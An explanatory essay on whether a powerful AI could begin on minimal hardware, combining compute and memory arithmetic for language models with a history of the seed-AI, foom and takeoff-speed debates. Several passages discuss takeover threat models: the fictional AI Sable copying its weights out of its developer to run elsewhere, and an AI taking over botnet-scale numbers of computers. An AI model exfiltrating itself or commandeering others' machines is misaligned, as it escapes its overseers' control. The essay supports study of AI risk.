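# Could a powerful AI start from minimal hardware? From compact seed programs to large trained models

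## What it takes to create, store and run an AI

Writers on AI risk have long asked whether a very powerful AI could begin on one ordinary machine and grow from there. The early version of the question concerned a seed AI, a term coined by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. In a typical definition, from the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, a seed AI is a program that starts with minimal intelligence and rewrites its own source code, without human help, until it reasons at least as well as a person. Foom is the usual word for a fast, local jump in one AI's capability, over weeks or hours rather than years.

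The strongest AI systems of 2026 are large language models, which generate text piece by piece. Creating one takes thousands of processors running for months.

Whether an AI could start from minimal hardware depends first on what "minimal" means, because an AI can be small in four ways: its source code can be short, the finished system can take up few bytes of storage, it can run on cheap hardware, and creating it can take little computation. Being small in one way does not make an AI small in the others. For example, a program short enough to print on a page may need a data centre before it can do anything useful.

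### Short programs and large weights

The code that creates a language model can be very short. Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) trains and runs a tiny model of the same general type as ChatGPT in 200 lines of Python. The program works from a list of 32,000 first names, and after about a minute on a laptop it produces plausible new ones, such as "kamon" and "vialan". The model stores what it has learned in its weights, or parameters, which are numbers that start out random and that training adjusts. Microgpt has 4,192 of them. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.6 billion, and Karpathy puts modern models in the hundreds of billions. In his view, the core algorithm is the same in microgpt and modern models, and everything else in a production system is there for efficiency.

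Karpathy's nanochat project is one step up. Its roughly 8,000 lines of code train a small chatbot that can hold a conversation of sorts. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, reports that training takes about four hours on eight rented data-centre cards and costs around $100. The model has 561 million weights, which fill a little over a gigabyte at 2 bytes each. Willison expects it to run even on a Raspberry Pi, a very cheap hobbyist computer.

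A seed AI, as early writers imagined it, would differ little from a language model in the length of its code. The main differences are in storage, the hardware needed to run the system, and the computation needed to create it. Early writers expected a seed program's power to come from its design, while a language model's ability lies in its weights, which can fill hundreds of gigabytes and are not written by hand.

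### Creating a model and running it

Training is the computation that sets the weights. The program takes a passage of text, predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) and measures how far off the prediction was. It then works backwards to find which way to adjust each weight to reduce the error, and adjusts them all slightly. Training a large model repeats this over trillions of tokens. Inference is running the finished model. The program computes one token, adds it to the text and repeats, and the weights stay fixed unless someone trains the model further.

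Training and inference both consist of arithmetic, usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number a machine does per second. Training takes about six FLOP per weight per token, according to a common rule that the chip company MatX traces to 2020 work by Kaplan and colleagues. Inference takes about two, one multiplication and one addition.

DeepSeek-V3 is a good example because the Chinese company DeepSeek published details about it that OpenAI and Anthropic have not published about their own models. It was released in December 2024 as an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run, though stronger models have appeared since. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are used for any given token, and a training text of 14.8 trillion tokens. Six times 37 billion times 14.8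 trillion is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The same rule gives less than half a billion FLOP for microgpt, so the two training runs differ by a factor of around 10¹⁶.

DeepSeek trained its model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 data-centre cards in under two months. This took 2.788 million card-hours, or more than 300 years on a single card. At a rental price of $2 per card-hour, the run cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and trial runs. It still used little computing for its time. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) compares it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 30.84 million hours on the more powerful H100 card.

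Running the finished model takes very little computation compared with training it. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 74 billion FLOP to generate one token, so the computation used to train it could generate roughly 44 trillion tokens.

Training also needs far more memory than running a model. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives figures for a model with 13 billion weights. Running it takes 26 GB for the weights, at 2 bytes each. Training it might take 40 GB for the weights, 100 GB for the running averages the training program keeps for each weight, and around 2.5 terabytes for intermediate results that the program needs when it works backwards. Processing less text at a time would shrink the last figure, but the other 140 GB would remain, which is more than five times the 26 GB that the finished model's weights take up.

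### How much memory a model needs

For a finished model, a simple rule gives the memory:

memory = number of weights × bytes per weight + working memory

A weight stored at 16 bits takes 2 bytes, so Llama 70B, with its 70 billion weights, fills 140 GB, as Willison points out. Quantization shrinks the model by storing each weight with fewer bits. A weight takes one byte at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits.

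Most of the working memory goes to the key-value (KV) cache, which stores intermediate results for every token so far. This saves the machine from processing the whole text again each time it adds a word. The cache grows with the text. For very long texts, it can rival or exceed the weights in size, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

The weights of a 32-billion-weight model stored at 4 bits would in principle take up 16 GB, but they take up about 17 GB in practice because typical 4-bit formats average 0.54 bytes per weight, the figure that the research group Epoch AI uses. Epoch AI adds about 7 GB of cache for a text of 8,000 tokens and 2 GB of overhead, which brings the total to between 26 and 27 GB. That fits on one RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 GB that Epoch AI priced at under $2,500. The older RTX 4090 has 24 GB, so it can run the model only with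 a shorter text. Models that reason at length before they answer can average 20,000 tokens of output, which raises Epoch AI's estimate for the cache to about 16 GB and the total past 32 GB, although developers have ways to shrink the cache.

DeepSeek ships DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights at 8 bits each, so they need about 671 GB. (The files on disk totalled 687.9 GB when the model was released (Willison, 2024).) A standard data-centre server has eight cards, and eight H100s with 80 GB each provide 640 GB, which is too little for the weights even before counting working memory. The documentation for SGLang, a program for running large models, recommends two such servers, or one with eight H200 cards, which have more memory.

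The cache takes relatively little memory here because DeepSeek designed the model to keep it small. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) report that it uses 70 KB per token, compared with 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B. A 128,000-token text therefore adds only about 9 GB.

Reducing precision to 4 bits cuts the memory requirement considerably. In *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, Yuan and Long (2026) estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model of the same size and architecture, needs about 400 GB at that precision. One server with eight H100s, which they price at about $350,000, can hold that.

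### Why memory speed limits output

A machine with enough memory may still run a model too slowly to be of use. To produce one token, the processor has to fetch from memory every weight that the token requires. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and the processor moves on to the next. The following token depends on this one, so the processor cannot start on it early, and the whole round of fetching begins again. What limits the speed is memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that can travel from memory to the arithmetic units:

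time per token ≥ (bytes of weights used + bytes of cache) ÷ bandwidth

Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models* calculates that a model filling an H100's 80 GB of memory can produce at most 42 tokens a second, because the card moves about 3.3 terabytes a second and so takes 24 milliseconds to read the full 80 GB. The RTX 5090 moves about 1.8 terabytes a second, which allows the 32-billion-weight model from the previous example to produce roughly 100 tokens a second at the start of a text and about 75 once the text has reached 8,000 tokens.

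The arithmetic units are meanwhile mostly idle. With 8-bit weights, generating text for one user takes about two operations per byte of weights, and by Yuan and Long's figures the RTX 5090 could do 468 in the time it needs to fetch that byte. A machine's FLOP/s rating is therefore a poor guide to how fast it generates text for a single user, and it has become a worse one over time. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that from 2012 to 2022 the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's processors rose 80-fold and their memory bandwidth only 17-fold. Arithmetic speed is, however, the main limit in training and when a model processes a long prompt, because the processor can then handle many tokens at once and use each weight many times per fetch.

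The bandwidth formula gives an upper limit, and expensive cards fall further below it than cheaper ones. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) tested models of 7 to 8 billion weights on four Nvidia cards, serving one user at a time. The L4, a modest card with a peak bandwidth of 300 GB a second, reached about 81% of its peak. The H100, with a peak of 3,350 GB a second, reached 27%, so it had eleven times the L4's peak bandwidth but achieved less than four times as much in use.

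### Mixture of experts

DeepSeek-V3 would be very slow if every token needed all 671 billion weights, so it uses a design called a mixture of experts. A language model is a stack of layers, and this design splits a large part of a layer into many parallel blocks, the experts. For each token, a small component called the router scores the experts, sends the token to the few with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs in proportion to those scores. In DeepSeek-V3, such a layer has 256 experts to choose from and uses eight at a time, along with a shared expert that processes every token. Each token therefore uses only 37 billion weights, about one-eighteenth of the model, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025).

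The machine still has to store the other seventeen-eighteenths of the model, because any expert may be needed for the next token. The router selects experts afresh for every token, and DeepSeek trained the model to spread its work evenly among them. A mixture of experts therefore needs the memory of a very large model but runs at roughly the speed of a much smaller one.

That trade suits cheap machines, because ordinary computer memory costs far less per gigabyte than the memory on a data-centre card, though it is slower. At 4 bits per weight and 20 tokens a second, DeepSeek-V3 must read about 370 GB of weights from memory each second. A model of the same total size without experts would have to read 6.7 TB each second, twice what an H100 can deliver. Zhao and colleagues, who work at DeepSeek, report that the complete model reaches nearly 20 tokens a second on a server that costs about $10,000,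 including a consumer graphics card. No such card can hold the whole model, so most of the weights must be in the server's ordinary memory.

Their price dates from May 2025, and memory has since become more expensive. Ma and Patterson report that prices for every kind of memory and storage surged in 2026. Apple's Mac Studio, a desktop computer, used to come with up to 512 GB of memory, enough for the 4-bit version of a model this size. According to Yuan and Long, Apple withdrew that option during the shortage, and the Mac Studio now comes with at most 96 GB.

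Large operators also benefit from serving many people at once. When a hundred users are waiting for their next token, one fetch of a weight can serve all of them. With experts, the users' tokens scatter over 256 blocks and each block receives only a few, so it takes thousands of simultaneous users to keep the processors busy. DeepSeek spreads the experts over 144 cards for this purpose. Yuan and Long estimate that DeepSeek-R1's output costs about $21 per million tokens on a single eight-card server at a comfortable speed, and $0.26 on a cluster of 96 cards. They make the case for one vendor's chip, so their comparisons deserve some caution, but sharing fetches does lower the cost per token. Assuming the same two years of constant use, the $10,000 server would produce text at about $8 per million tokens before electricity, some thirty times the cluster's cost.

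## The early case for a small self-improving program

The idea that machines could design ever better machines is older than the idea that this could start on cheap hardware. The British statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing, expected the process to begin on an enormously expensive machine. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one. Good called what would follow an "intelligence explosion".

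Good based his hardware estimate on the brain. By his count, the human cortex has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of synapses, all working at the same time. Electronic parts might be a million times faster than neurons, but he still thought the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", and he expected it to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". At ten dollars per artificial neuron, simulating all of a person's neurons might cost a hundred billion dollars. He doubted that anyone would put up more than about 100 million pounds before the machine existed. The network would learn from experience through positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does.

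Good's machine therefore has more in common with a large language model than with a seed AI. He expected cheaper designs to come only after an expensive machine had been built. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he imagined people starting with a machine with the mental potential of a small lizard, then spending many times as much on one that matched a human baby. They would educate it, teach it how it was built, and "ask it to design a far more economical and larger machine".

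### Yudkowsky's seed AI

Yudkowsky kept Good's feedback loop and gave most weight to the program's design. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set out a path to a seed AI by 2010. Programmers would first build a new programming language and a set of AI modules, each able to reason about one subject. They would then add modules for source code, followed by a compiler that could translate any program, including the AI's own, into a form the AI understood. Yudkowsky expected this to produce a highly optimised design but no original ideas. In the last stage, programmers would build a seed AI called Elisson and explain the purpose of every part to it, so that it could redesign itself as well as speed itself up.

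His plan was vague about the hardware. At some point, he wrote, the research version of Elisson would show flashes of creativity and then reach the limits of its machine. The hardware it needed next might already be in the institute's basement, or cost a couple of million dollars to rent for a few days, or not exist yet. In the last case, the researchers would keep working until a much better supercomputer was available.

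Yudkowsky had originally meant to spread the program across the Internet, and he wrote in a June 1999 mailing-list post that he had to make sure "there's an Internet capable of running it". He dropped the idea because it would attract public opposition and regulation. So the founding text of the seed AI view describes a small organisation with a rented supercomputer, and a cheap machine is only its most favourable case.

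Yudkowsky's later writing put still more weight on design. *Milestones for GISAI* (2001) sets out milestones for the system he described in *General Intelligence and Seed AI*. The first is that the parts work in isolation, and the second is that they work together to produce one thought, which the programmers have choreographed in advance. Neither milestone involves any particular amount of computing. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he called it extremely questionable to assume that large computers are what makes AI possible.

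### The argument for a small start

No single text sets out the whole argument, but together they support this version:

1. General intelligence rests on a limited number of insights, which a small team could find and write down as a program.
2. AI is held back by missing software, and computers are already fast enough or soon will be.
3. The first working AI will therefore find far more hardware in the world than it needs.
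4. A program that understands its own code can improve it, and each improvement helps it find the next.
5. The first version can therefore be weak, and can start on little hardware.

The claim about insights goes back to Turing. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) recounts Turing's estimate that sixty programmers could write an adult mind by hand in fifty years, as a program of about a billion bits, or 125 MB. As a shortcut, Turing suggested programming a child's mind and teaching it, because he hoped that the child's brain contained "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". In *Essentials of general intelligence*, a book chapter from the early 2000s, the AI developer Peter Voss similarly proposed that general intelligence consists of a limited number of components and that, given the right design, the hardware of the day was adequate.

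In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky denied that AI was a matter of "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware" and expected a huge coding project. His *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) described the mind as a complex system of specialised processes that depend on one another. The argument for a small starting program can still hold, since a complicated program may be far smaller than the weights of a large model, but it requires people to be able to work out the design and write it down.

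Yudkowsky's best evidence for the small-program view came from evolution. Natural selection produced human intelligence through random mutation, without foresight. He argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that designing a mind therefore cannot require great sophistication in principle. He also noted that human brains look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains with some adjustments, which suggests that few new inventions separate the two. But a scaled-up brain also has more hardware, so this comparison supports the small-program view less than it seems to.

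### How much computing would it take?

The 2013 paper also contains the most detailed early argument that hardware is not the limit. Yudkowsky argues that humanity's total computing power is a misleading measure of the hardware an AI would need. Seven billion people, each with 100 billion neurons, 1,000 synapses per neuron and 100 firings a second, perform roughly 10²⁶ operations a second, which would take an impossible amount of hardware to match. But most people are not scientists, and scientists spend much of their time on other things and need years of schooling to learn what others already know. They also have to communicate through speech, whereas an AI could directly copy what it had learned.

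Individual brains are inefficient too, at least for tasks evolution did not shape them for. The chess program Deep Rybka 3.0 played far better than Garry Kasparov while using 2.8 billion operations a second. A crude estimate for one brain is 10¹⁶ operations a second, over three million times as many. Yudkowsky concluded that the computing power humanity effectively applies to a problem such as AI design may be "within easy range of what a moderately well-funded project could simply buy".

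Chess is a favourable example because its rules fit on a page and a program can play it well while knowing nothing else. Scientific research draws on a great deal of knowledge about the world, which an AI has to store. The estimate also counts only operations per second and leaves out memory, which often determines whether a machine can run a model, as the previous section showed.

### How a program would improve itself

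Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who was trying to build a self-improving system, gave a more concrete account in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007). He said the system would need formal models of its own program, its programming language, the logic it reasons in and the hardware it runs on. It would write and run code, monitor how well that code performed, reason about possible changes to itself, and make the ones that helped. No such system existed at the time, though he knew of at least five groups working on one.

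Omohundro also argued that any sufficiently capable AI with goals would have a reason to improve itself, because a better version would be more effective at everything it did afterwards. He thought more computing power would also help with almost any goal, so a small AI would not need instructions to grow. He expected computers to match the human brain in power by around 2030.

Omohundro cited a theoretical result by Marcus Hutter that appears to show how much a short program can do. Hutter described an algorithm that, on large enough instances of any well-defined problem, takes at most about five times as long as the fastest possible program. It spends nearly all its time running the best method found so far, and the rest searching for a proof that some other method is faster. The algorithm is also one of the shortest programs for the job, but finding the proofs can take an enormous amount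 of computation, so an instance may have to be extremely large before this time limit holds. Omohundro said the result was not directly practical.

Self-improvement can also stop early. An optimising compiler is a program that makes other programs run faster, and programmers can run it on itself. The new version works faster but produces the same output, so repeating the process gains nothing. An explosion requires each improvement to lead, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size.

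Yudkowsky thought Good had set the bar for an intelligence explosion much too high by 2013 standards, since an AI need not surpass people at everything to be good at designing AI. It might have worse ideas than human computer scientists but try many more of them, search more cleverly than evolution did, and use each gain immediately in its next search. His median estimate was that starting an explosion would take much more than an improved optimising compiler, but significantly less than an AI with the ability of the mathematician John von Neumann running fast and in parallel.

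Yudkowsky also described how a small self-improving program could fail. Mice would have a hard time improving the design of mice, and programs below the human level might likewise make no progress without "unaffordably vast amounts of computation". People would then have to keep improving the AI themselves until it could do computer science about as well as they can. A small start would work only if such programs can improve themselves with less computation, and Yudkowsky's paper includes no experiment that settles whether they can.

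### The compute overhang

If the argument about software is right, a delay in writing the software makes the eventual jump larger. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines a hardware overhang, also called a compute overhang, as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone writes the software. As soon as one such system exists, there can be a great many.

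Hall assumed that computers of a given price become 1,000 times faster in ten years. On that assumption, a human-level AI moved to hardware ten years newer could read a book in one second and take a college course in ten minutes, with no improvement to its program. An AI whose software was developed ten years after affordable hardware had reached the human level would have that speed from its first day.

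Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) reports that a number of prominent writers had expected processing power beyond that of the human brain to become cheap within a few decades and the software to follow within two more, so that human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. The paper asks what happens if the software takes longer than the hardware. Sandberg's summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), argues that an early transition would probably be slower and more predictable than a late one. An early AI would barely fit on the best machines of its day, so its growth would have to wait for better hardware, while a late one could use the overhang, spreading at once across machines that people had bought for other purposes.

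*Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) quotes a more dramatic prediction from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, that the first AI would probably run on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than it needed, with "an Internet worth of computers to take over". Taking over machines on that scale was plausible. In his 2007 talk, Omohundro mentioned that the Storm Worm malware had infected between one and 100 million computers, and that some people thought the resulting network might be the world's largest supercomputer.

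However, the size of an overhang depends on how much computing the AI needs. A program of a few megabytes could run on almost any of those machines, but very few of them could run a model of hundreds of gigabytes on their own. Large models also create a different kind of overhang, because training a model takes so much more computation than running it that the cluster that trained it can run many copies. This helps whoever controls the cluster, but not an AI on minimal hardware.

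Some writers have concluded from the overhang that it is safer to invent human-level AI sooner, before more chips are spread around the world. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), thinks it is too late for that, because he expects a single gaming PC to be enough. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means an AI as capable as a very able human scientist.)

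### The 286 and the 1995 home computer

Yudkowsky made his boldest claims about hardware later, in a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo that Byrnes quotes. Ngo asked how much more people could get out of existing hardware through better algorithms alone. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence could probably do "human-equivalent human-speed general intelligence on a 286", an Intel chip from 1982. He added that he would not be surprised if the weakest machine on which people could eventually run AGI was a home computer from 1995, though getting fairly close to that might take a hundred years or a thousand.

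Both remarks concern the minimum hardware that could run a mind after someone far more capable, or many generations of people, had perfected the program. They do not imply that the first AGI would run on such a machine, or that anyone could create an AGI on one. People who cite the 286 remark as Yudkowsky's forecast of how AI would begin misread it. If he is right, though, practically every computer in the world is powerful enough to run a human-level AI, and the overhang is as large as it could be.

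Byrnes knows of no written justification for either claim, and he gives two objections to the 286. The first is that it was too slow to process live video, which takes at least a few operations for every pixel of every frame. Video at 640 by 480 pixels and 30 frames a second contains about 9 million pixels per second. Common versions of the 286 ran at 6 to 12 million clock cycles per second, and most instructions took more than one cycle. This objection is easy to answer, since a mind could use a much coarser picture, or text alone.

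Memory is the harder problem. A 286 can address at most 16 MB, and Byrnes suspects that the world is too complicated for any system to match human abilities with so little stored knowledge. The weights of Karpathy's small nanochat model take up more than sixty times as much space, and the model can barely hold a conversation. The billion bits Turing estimated would not fit either.

A program can sometimes make up for a lack of memory by recomputing results each time it needs them. As Omohundro explained in his talk, storing the answers a program often needs makes it faster but takes more space. The 286 is too slow to rely on recomputing, as Byrnes points out, and computation cannot recover facts such as the name of a city or the boiling point of a chemical if the machine has no record of them. A 1995 home computer had about as much main memory, but its hard disk typically held several hundred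 megabytes, so lack of storage is a weaker objection there, though reading from the disk was slow.

Neither objection is conclusive, because nobody knows how many bytes of knowledge a human-level mind needs. But Yudkowsky didn't estimate that number, so the 286 remark is best read as his opinion of how inefficient current methods are.

### The bootstrap fallacy

Critics of self-improving AI raised a simpler objection, that people had tried it for decades and it had always stalled. They called the belief that a machine could improve itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy". According to Hall, self-improvement was on the agenda of the 1956 Dartmouth conference that founded AI as a field, but the programs that followed either learned from experience within one narrow area or were general and "learned" only when people programmed them.

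Douglas Lenat's programs AM and Eurisko came closest to a small self-improving program. They searched for new concepts and rules of thumb by modifying the ones they had. They appeared to work well at first, but then stalled because the more such a program builds, the more possible changes it has to search through. *The Plan to Singularity* had praised Eurisko as the best existing example of a seed AI, so the two sides drew opposite lessons from it.

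Critics also argued on theoretical grounds that any learner fast enough to be useful must be limited. A system learns quickly only if it starts out favouring some kinds of explanation over others, and the stronger that bias, the narrower the range of things it can learn.

Hall replied that evolution faces the same growing search and by that reasoning should have got stuck at single-celled life, but it did not. He found science an even more convincing example. Individual scientists become set in their ways and eventually die, yet the scientific community keeps learning, with no apparent upper limit, and corrects its members' biases. If people can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of such machines. On this view, the stalled programs were below the level at which improvement can continue.

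This keeps self-improvement plausible but does not show that it could start small. Hall concluded that unlimited feedback would need a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, and that a takeoff would therefore be slower than others had imagined. He estimated that only the top ten or so supercomputers of 2007 could run even one human-level AI. After long optimisation, a mature version might need 10 to 100 trillion operations a second, which a modern gaming card can reach, but he expected early versions to need more.

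One of Hall's reasons for calm has not held up. He predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming was then among the least developed parts of AI. Programming became one of the first skilled jobs that language models did well. But those models were large networks trained on vast amounts of human text and code, and were not developed from Eurisko.

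### Where the story starts in 2025

Yudkowsky's account of how a takeover might begin has changed accordingly. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tell the story of Sable, an AI trained by a fictional company called Galvanic. Sable begins on 200,000 data-centre processors. It later copies its weights out of the company and runs them on other machines.

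Yudkowsky and Soares kept the idea of a single AI that gets ahead of human control and uses other people's computers, but they dropped the idea that it would start small. Galvanic's engineers did not write Sable's abilities into a compact program, as Elisson's makers were to do, and they do not understand how its weights produce those abilities. Sable can outwit its makers, but it cannot start in a basement, and it needs suitable hardware wherever it goes.

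## The case that powerful AI begins in a data centre

The economist Robin Hanson argued early on that the small beginning Yudkowsky described was unlikely. He thought capability comes from accumulated resources and many small improvements, far more than a single AI could make. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and others have since applied similar reasoning to the modern AI industry. They expect a powerful AI to exist first inside a large, well-funded project, because such projects have the hardware, the data and most of the people who make the improvements.

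### The Hanson-Yudkowsky debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question in blog posts in 2008 and in person in 2011, and both wrote more about it up to 2013. They agreed that machine intelligence would make the economy grow very quickly. Yudkowsky thought that one AI in a basement could improve itself until it out-thought all of humanity, whereas Hanson expected AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy to improve together. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn went through some 700 pages of the debate and picked out the predictions that later events could test.

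One disagreement between Yudkowsky and Hanson was about how many ideas separate a weak AI from a superhuman one. Yudkowsky estimated about ten, and thought only one or two of them might be important. Hanson thought that large insights were rare and that most tools also need "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community". A basement team could not find that many, though it might find ten.

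They also disagreed about hardware. Yudkowsky roughly estimated that a mind about as smart as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996. Hanson thought that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously", and that future superintelligences would get their abilities mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources".

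Hanson used "content" to mean everything that people have learned and passed on. He argued that the rest of humanity would still outcompete a group of people who were given better brains but left alone in a forest. Yudkowsky replied that humans had overtaken species with millions of years' head start because the human brain has a better design. He expected a well-designed AI to do without much of what people had accumulated.

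Yudkowsky expected AIs to have such different designs that they could not easily exchange what they had learned, so an AI that improved itself would keep the gains to itself. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they had in other technologies, and improvements to spread. If Hanson was right, it would be hard for one AI to get far ahead of the others.

### Whose predictions were better?

For each prediction, 1a3orn asked whose followers the next fifteen years would have surprised more.

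| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | 1a3orn's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or a computer emulation of a human brain? | AI | Emulation, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, weakly |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Do improvements in one project help the others? | Not much | Yes | Hanson |
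| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Can a good design replace what people have learned? | Largely | No | Unclear |
| Will progress come from a few large insights? | Yes | No | Hanson, on one reading |

The verdict on computing power is the most relevant to minimal hardware. Histories of modern AI usually begin with AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Its methods were mostly old, but its developers wrote the program to run on graphics cards, which let them train a much larger network in about a week. From 2012 to 2020, the computation used in training runs doubled every six months. According to 1a3orn, this would have been extremely surprising to anyone who had believed Yudkowsky.

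Yudkowsky's defenders reply that his model never ruled out powerful AI starting on huge amounts of hardware. He wrote in 2013 that he could not exclude "some large agency" developing AI that way from the beginning, although he expected AI to be mostly about algorithms. One defender proposed that if modern chips had been sent back to 2008, researchers would still have needed many years to work out how to use them, whereas with the papers describing modern methods they could have had a small GPT-style model working within a year.

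This is a good argument that methods were holding the field back, but a weaker one that powerful AI could start on minimal hardware, because researchers in 2008 would still have had to build a supercomputer from that year's graphics cards.

Yudkowsky has attributed the field's reliance on computing power to "cognitive limitations of the researchers rather than a basic fact about computer science". That may be true, but the record of human researchers can't confirm it. Like his 286 remark, his claim is about what far more capable designers could do, not how AI will probably arise.

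Yudkowsky also claims that he did better than Hanson overall. He says Hanson expected AI to need separate training for each subject, whereas GPT-3 handled many subjects with a simpler design than even he had expected. 1a3orn searched the debate for a prediction that a simple design could do this, but found only the claim that a human-level AI would work across many subjects, with no mention of how simple its design would be.

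Yudkowsky's other example is AlphaGo Zero, which in 2017 learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. Hanson answered that he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly without human content. Language models, which are far more general, learn from a large share of everything people have written.

Even if Yudkowsky is right about generality, that gives little support to the small-program view. GPT-3 had a simple design but needed 175 billion weights, about a hundred times as many as GPT-2.

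### Christiano on small groups

Christiano became the best-known defender of gradual progress after his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarises his forecast that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He reasons that anyone who can build an impressive machine could have built a slightly worse one a little earlier. In particular, people will have AI that is mediocre at improving itself before they have AI that is great at it. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

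Yudkowsky countered that a modest change to the brain between chimpanzees and humans led to nuclear weapons and spaceships. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting for the ability to develop technology, so it could leave large, easy gains unused for millions of years. AI companies do look for useful abilities, and they would make a trivial change if it made their product ten times better. A small project could overtake them only with the kind of easy gain that Christiano expects them to have found already.

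In an online discussion in 2022, Christiano applied this to team size. Hanson had found it implausible in 2008 that nine people could take over the world with an AI, and Christiano thought it looked even less plausible fourteen years later. Leading projects had billions of dollars in funding and negotiated enormous contracts for computing. Most of the work was engineering, and several companies were getting similar results with the same basic approach.

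Another participant objected that small teams often beat large ones in software, and that a leading system then cost only around $10 million to train, which ten people could raise. Christiano agreed that fewer than ten people had built GPT-2, but said it was very far from taking over the world. Ten months later OpenAI published a list of about 290 contributors to GPT-4, and the objector accepted this as evidence against his view.

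Christiano also predicted that large models would stay ahead, that budgets and teams would keep growing, and that gains from cleverness would keep shrinking. Budgets have grown as he expected, but his prediction about cleverness has been less accurate.

### How size became the route to capability

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then working with OpenAI, measured how a language model's loss depends on its size, its training text and the computation used to train it. Loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token. They found that it follows a power law, known as a scaling law:

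loss ∝ (training computation)^−0.05

Each tenfold increase in computation therefore lowered the loss by about 11%, as long as the model and the training text grew too. The gain was small but predictable, so a company could train a few small models, draw a line through the results and estimate a much larger model's loss before paying to train it. Companies could not predict from the loss which new abilities would appear, but GPT-3 could do many things that GPT-2 could not, which persuaded them to keep going.

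DeepMind revised the training recipe in 2022. It trained a model with 70 billion weights on much more text than usual, and the result beat its own 280-billion-weight model, which had taken about the same computation. The amount of computation mattered more than the number of weights. A smaller model could therefore be just as capable while needing less memory, but training it still took a large amount of computation.

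### Training runs, data centres and spending

xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, the largest training run on record, according to *Power & grid demand*, a web page that republishes Epoch AI's data. That is about 150 times as much as DeepSeek-V3 used. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is second, at about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Most companies keep these numbers secret, so the figures are mostly outside estimates and may miss larger runs.

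Data centres are easier to measure, because satellites can photograph them. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, first in early November. Its chips and servers could draw about 1,037 megawatts, compared with the average of about 800 megawatts used by the city of San Diego. By December SpaceX's Colossus 2 had overtaken it with 1,246 megawatts, and Musk said the site would roughly double in about thirty days, as Winer (2026) reports in *In ~30 days one single SpaceX data center will have more AI*.

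Epoch AI also finds that the record computing capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was equivalent to about 80,000 H100 cards. Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would reach the equivalent of 1.1 million in July 2026.

Spending has risen even faster at some companies. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. No small group can match that, and on this evidence Hanson and Christiano were right about where the leading systems would be built.

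### Better models from less computation

GPT-5 took about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train by the same estimates, roughly a sixth of what GPT-4.5 took, although GPT-5 was the later and more capable model.

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 4, 2026). Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates of the models' training computation had typically been too high, and that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years.

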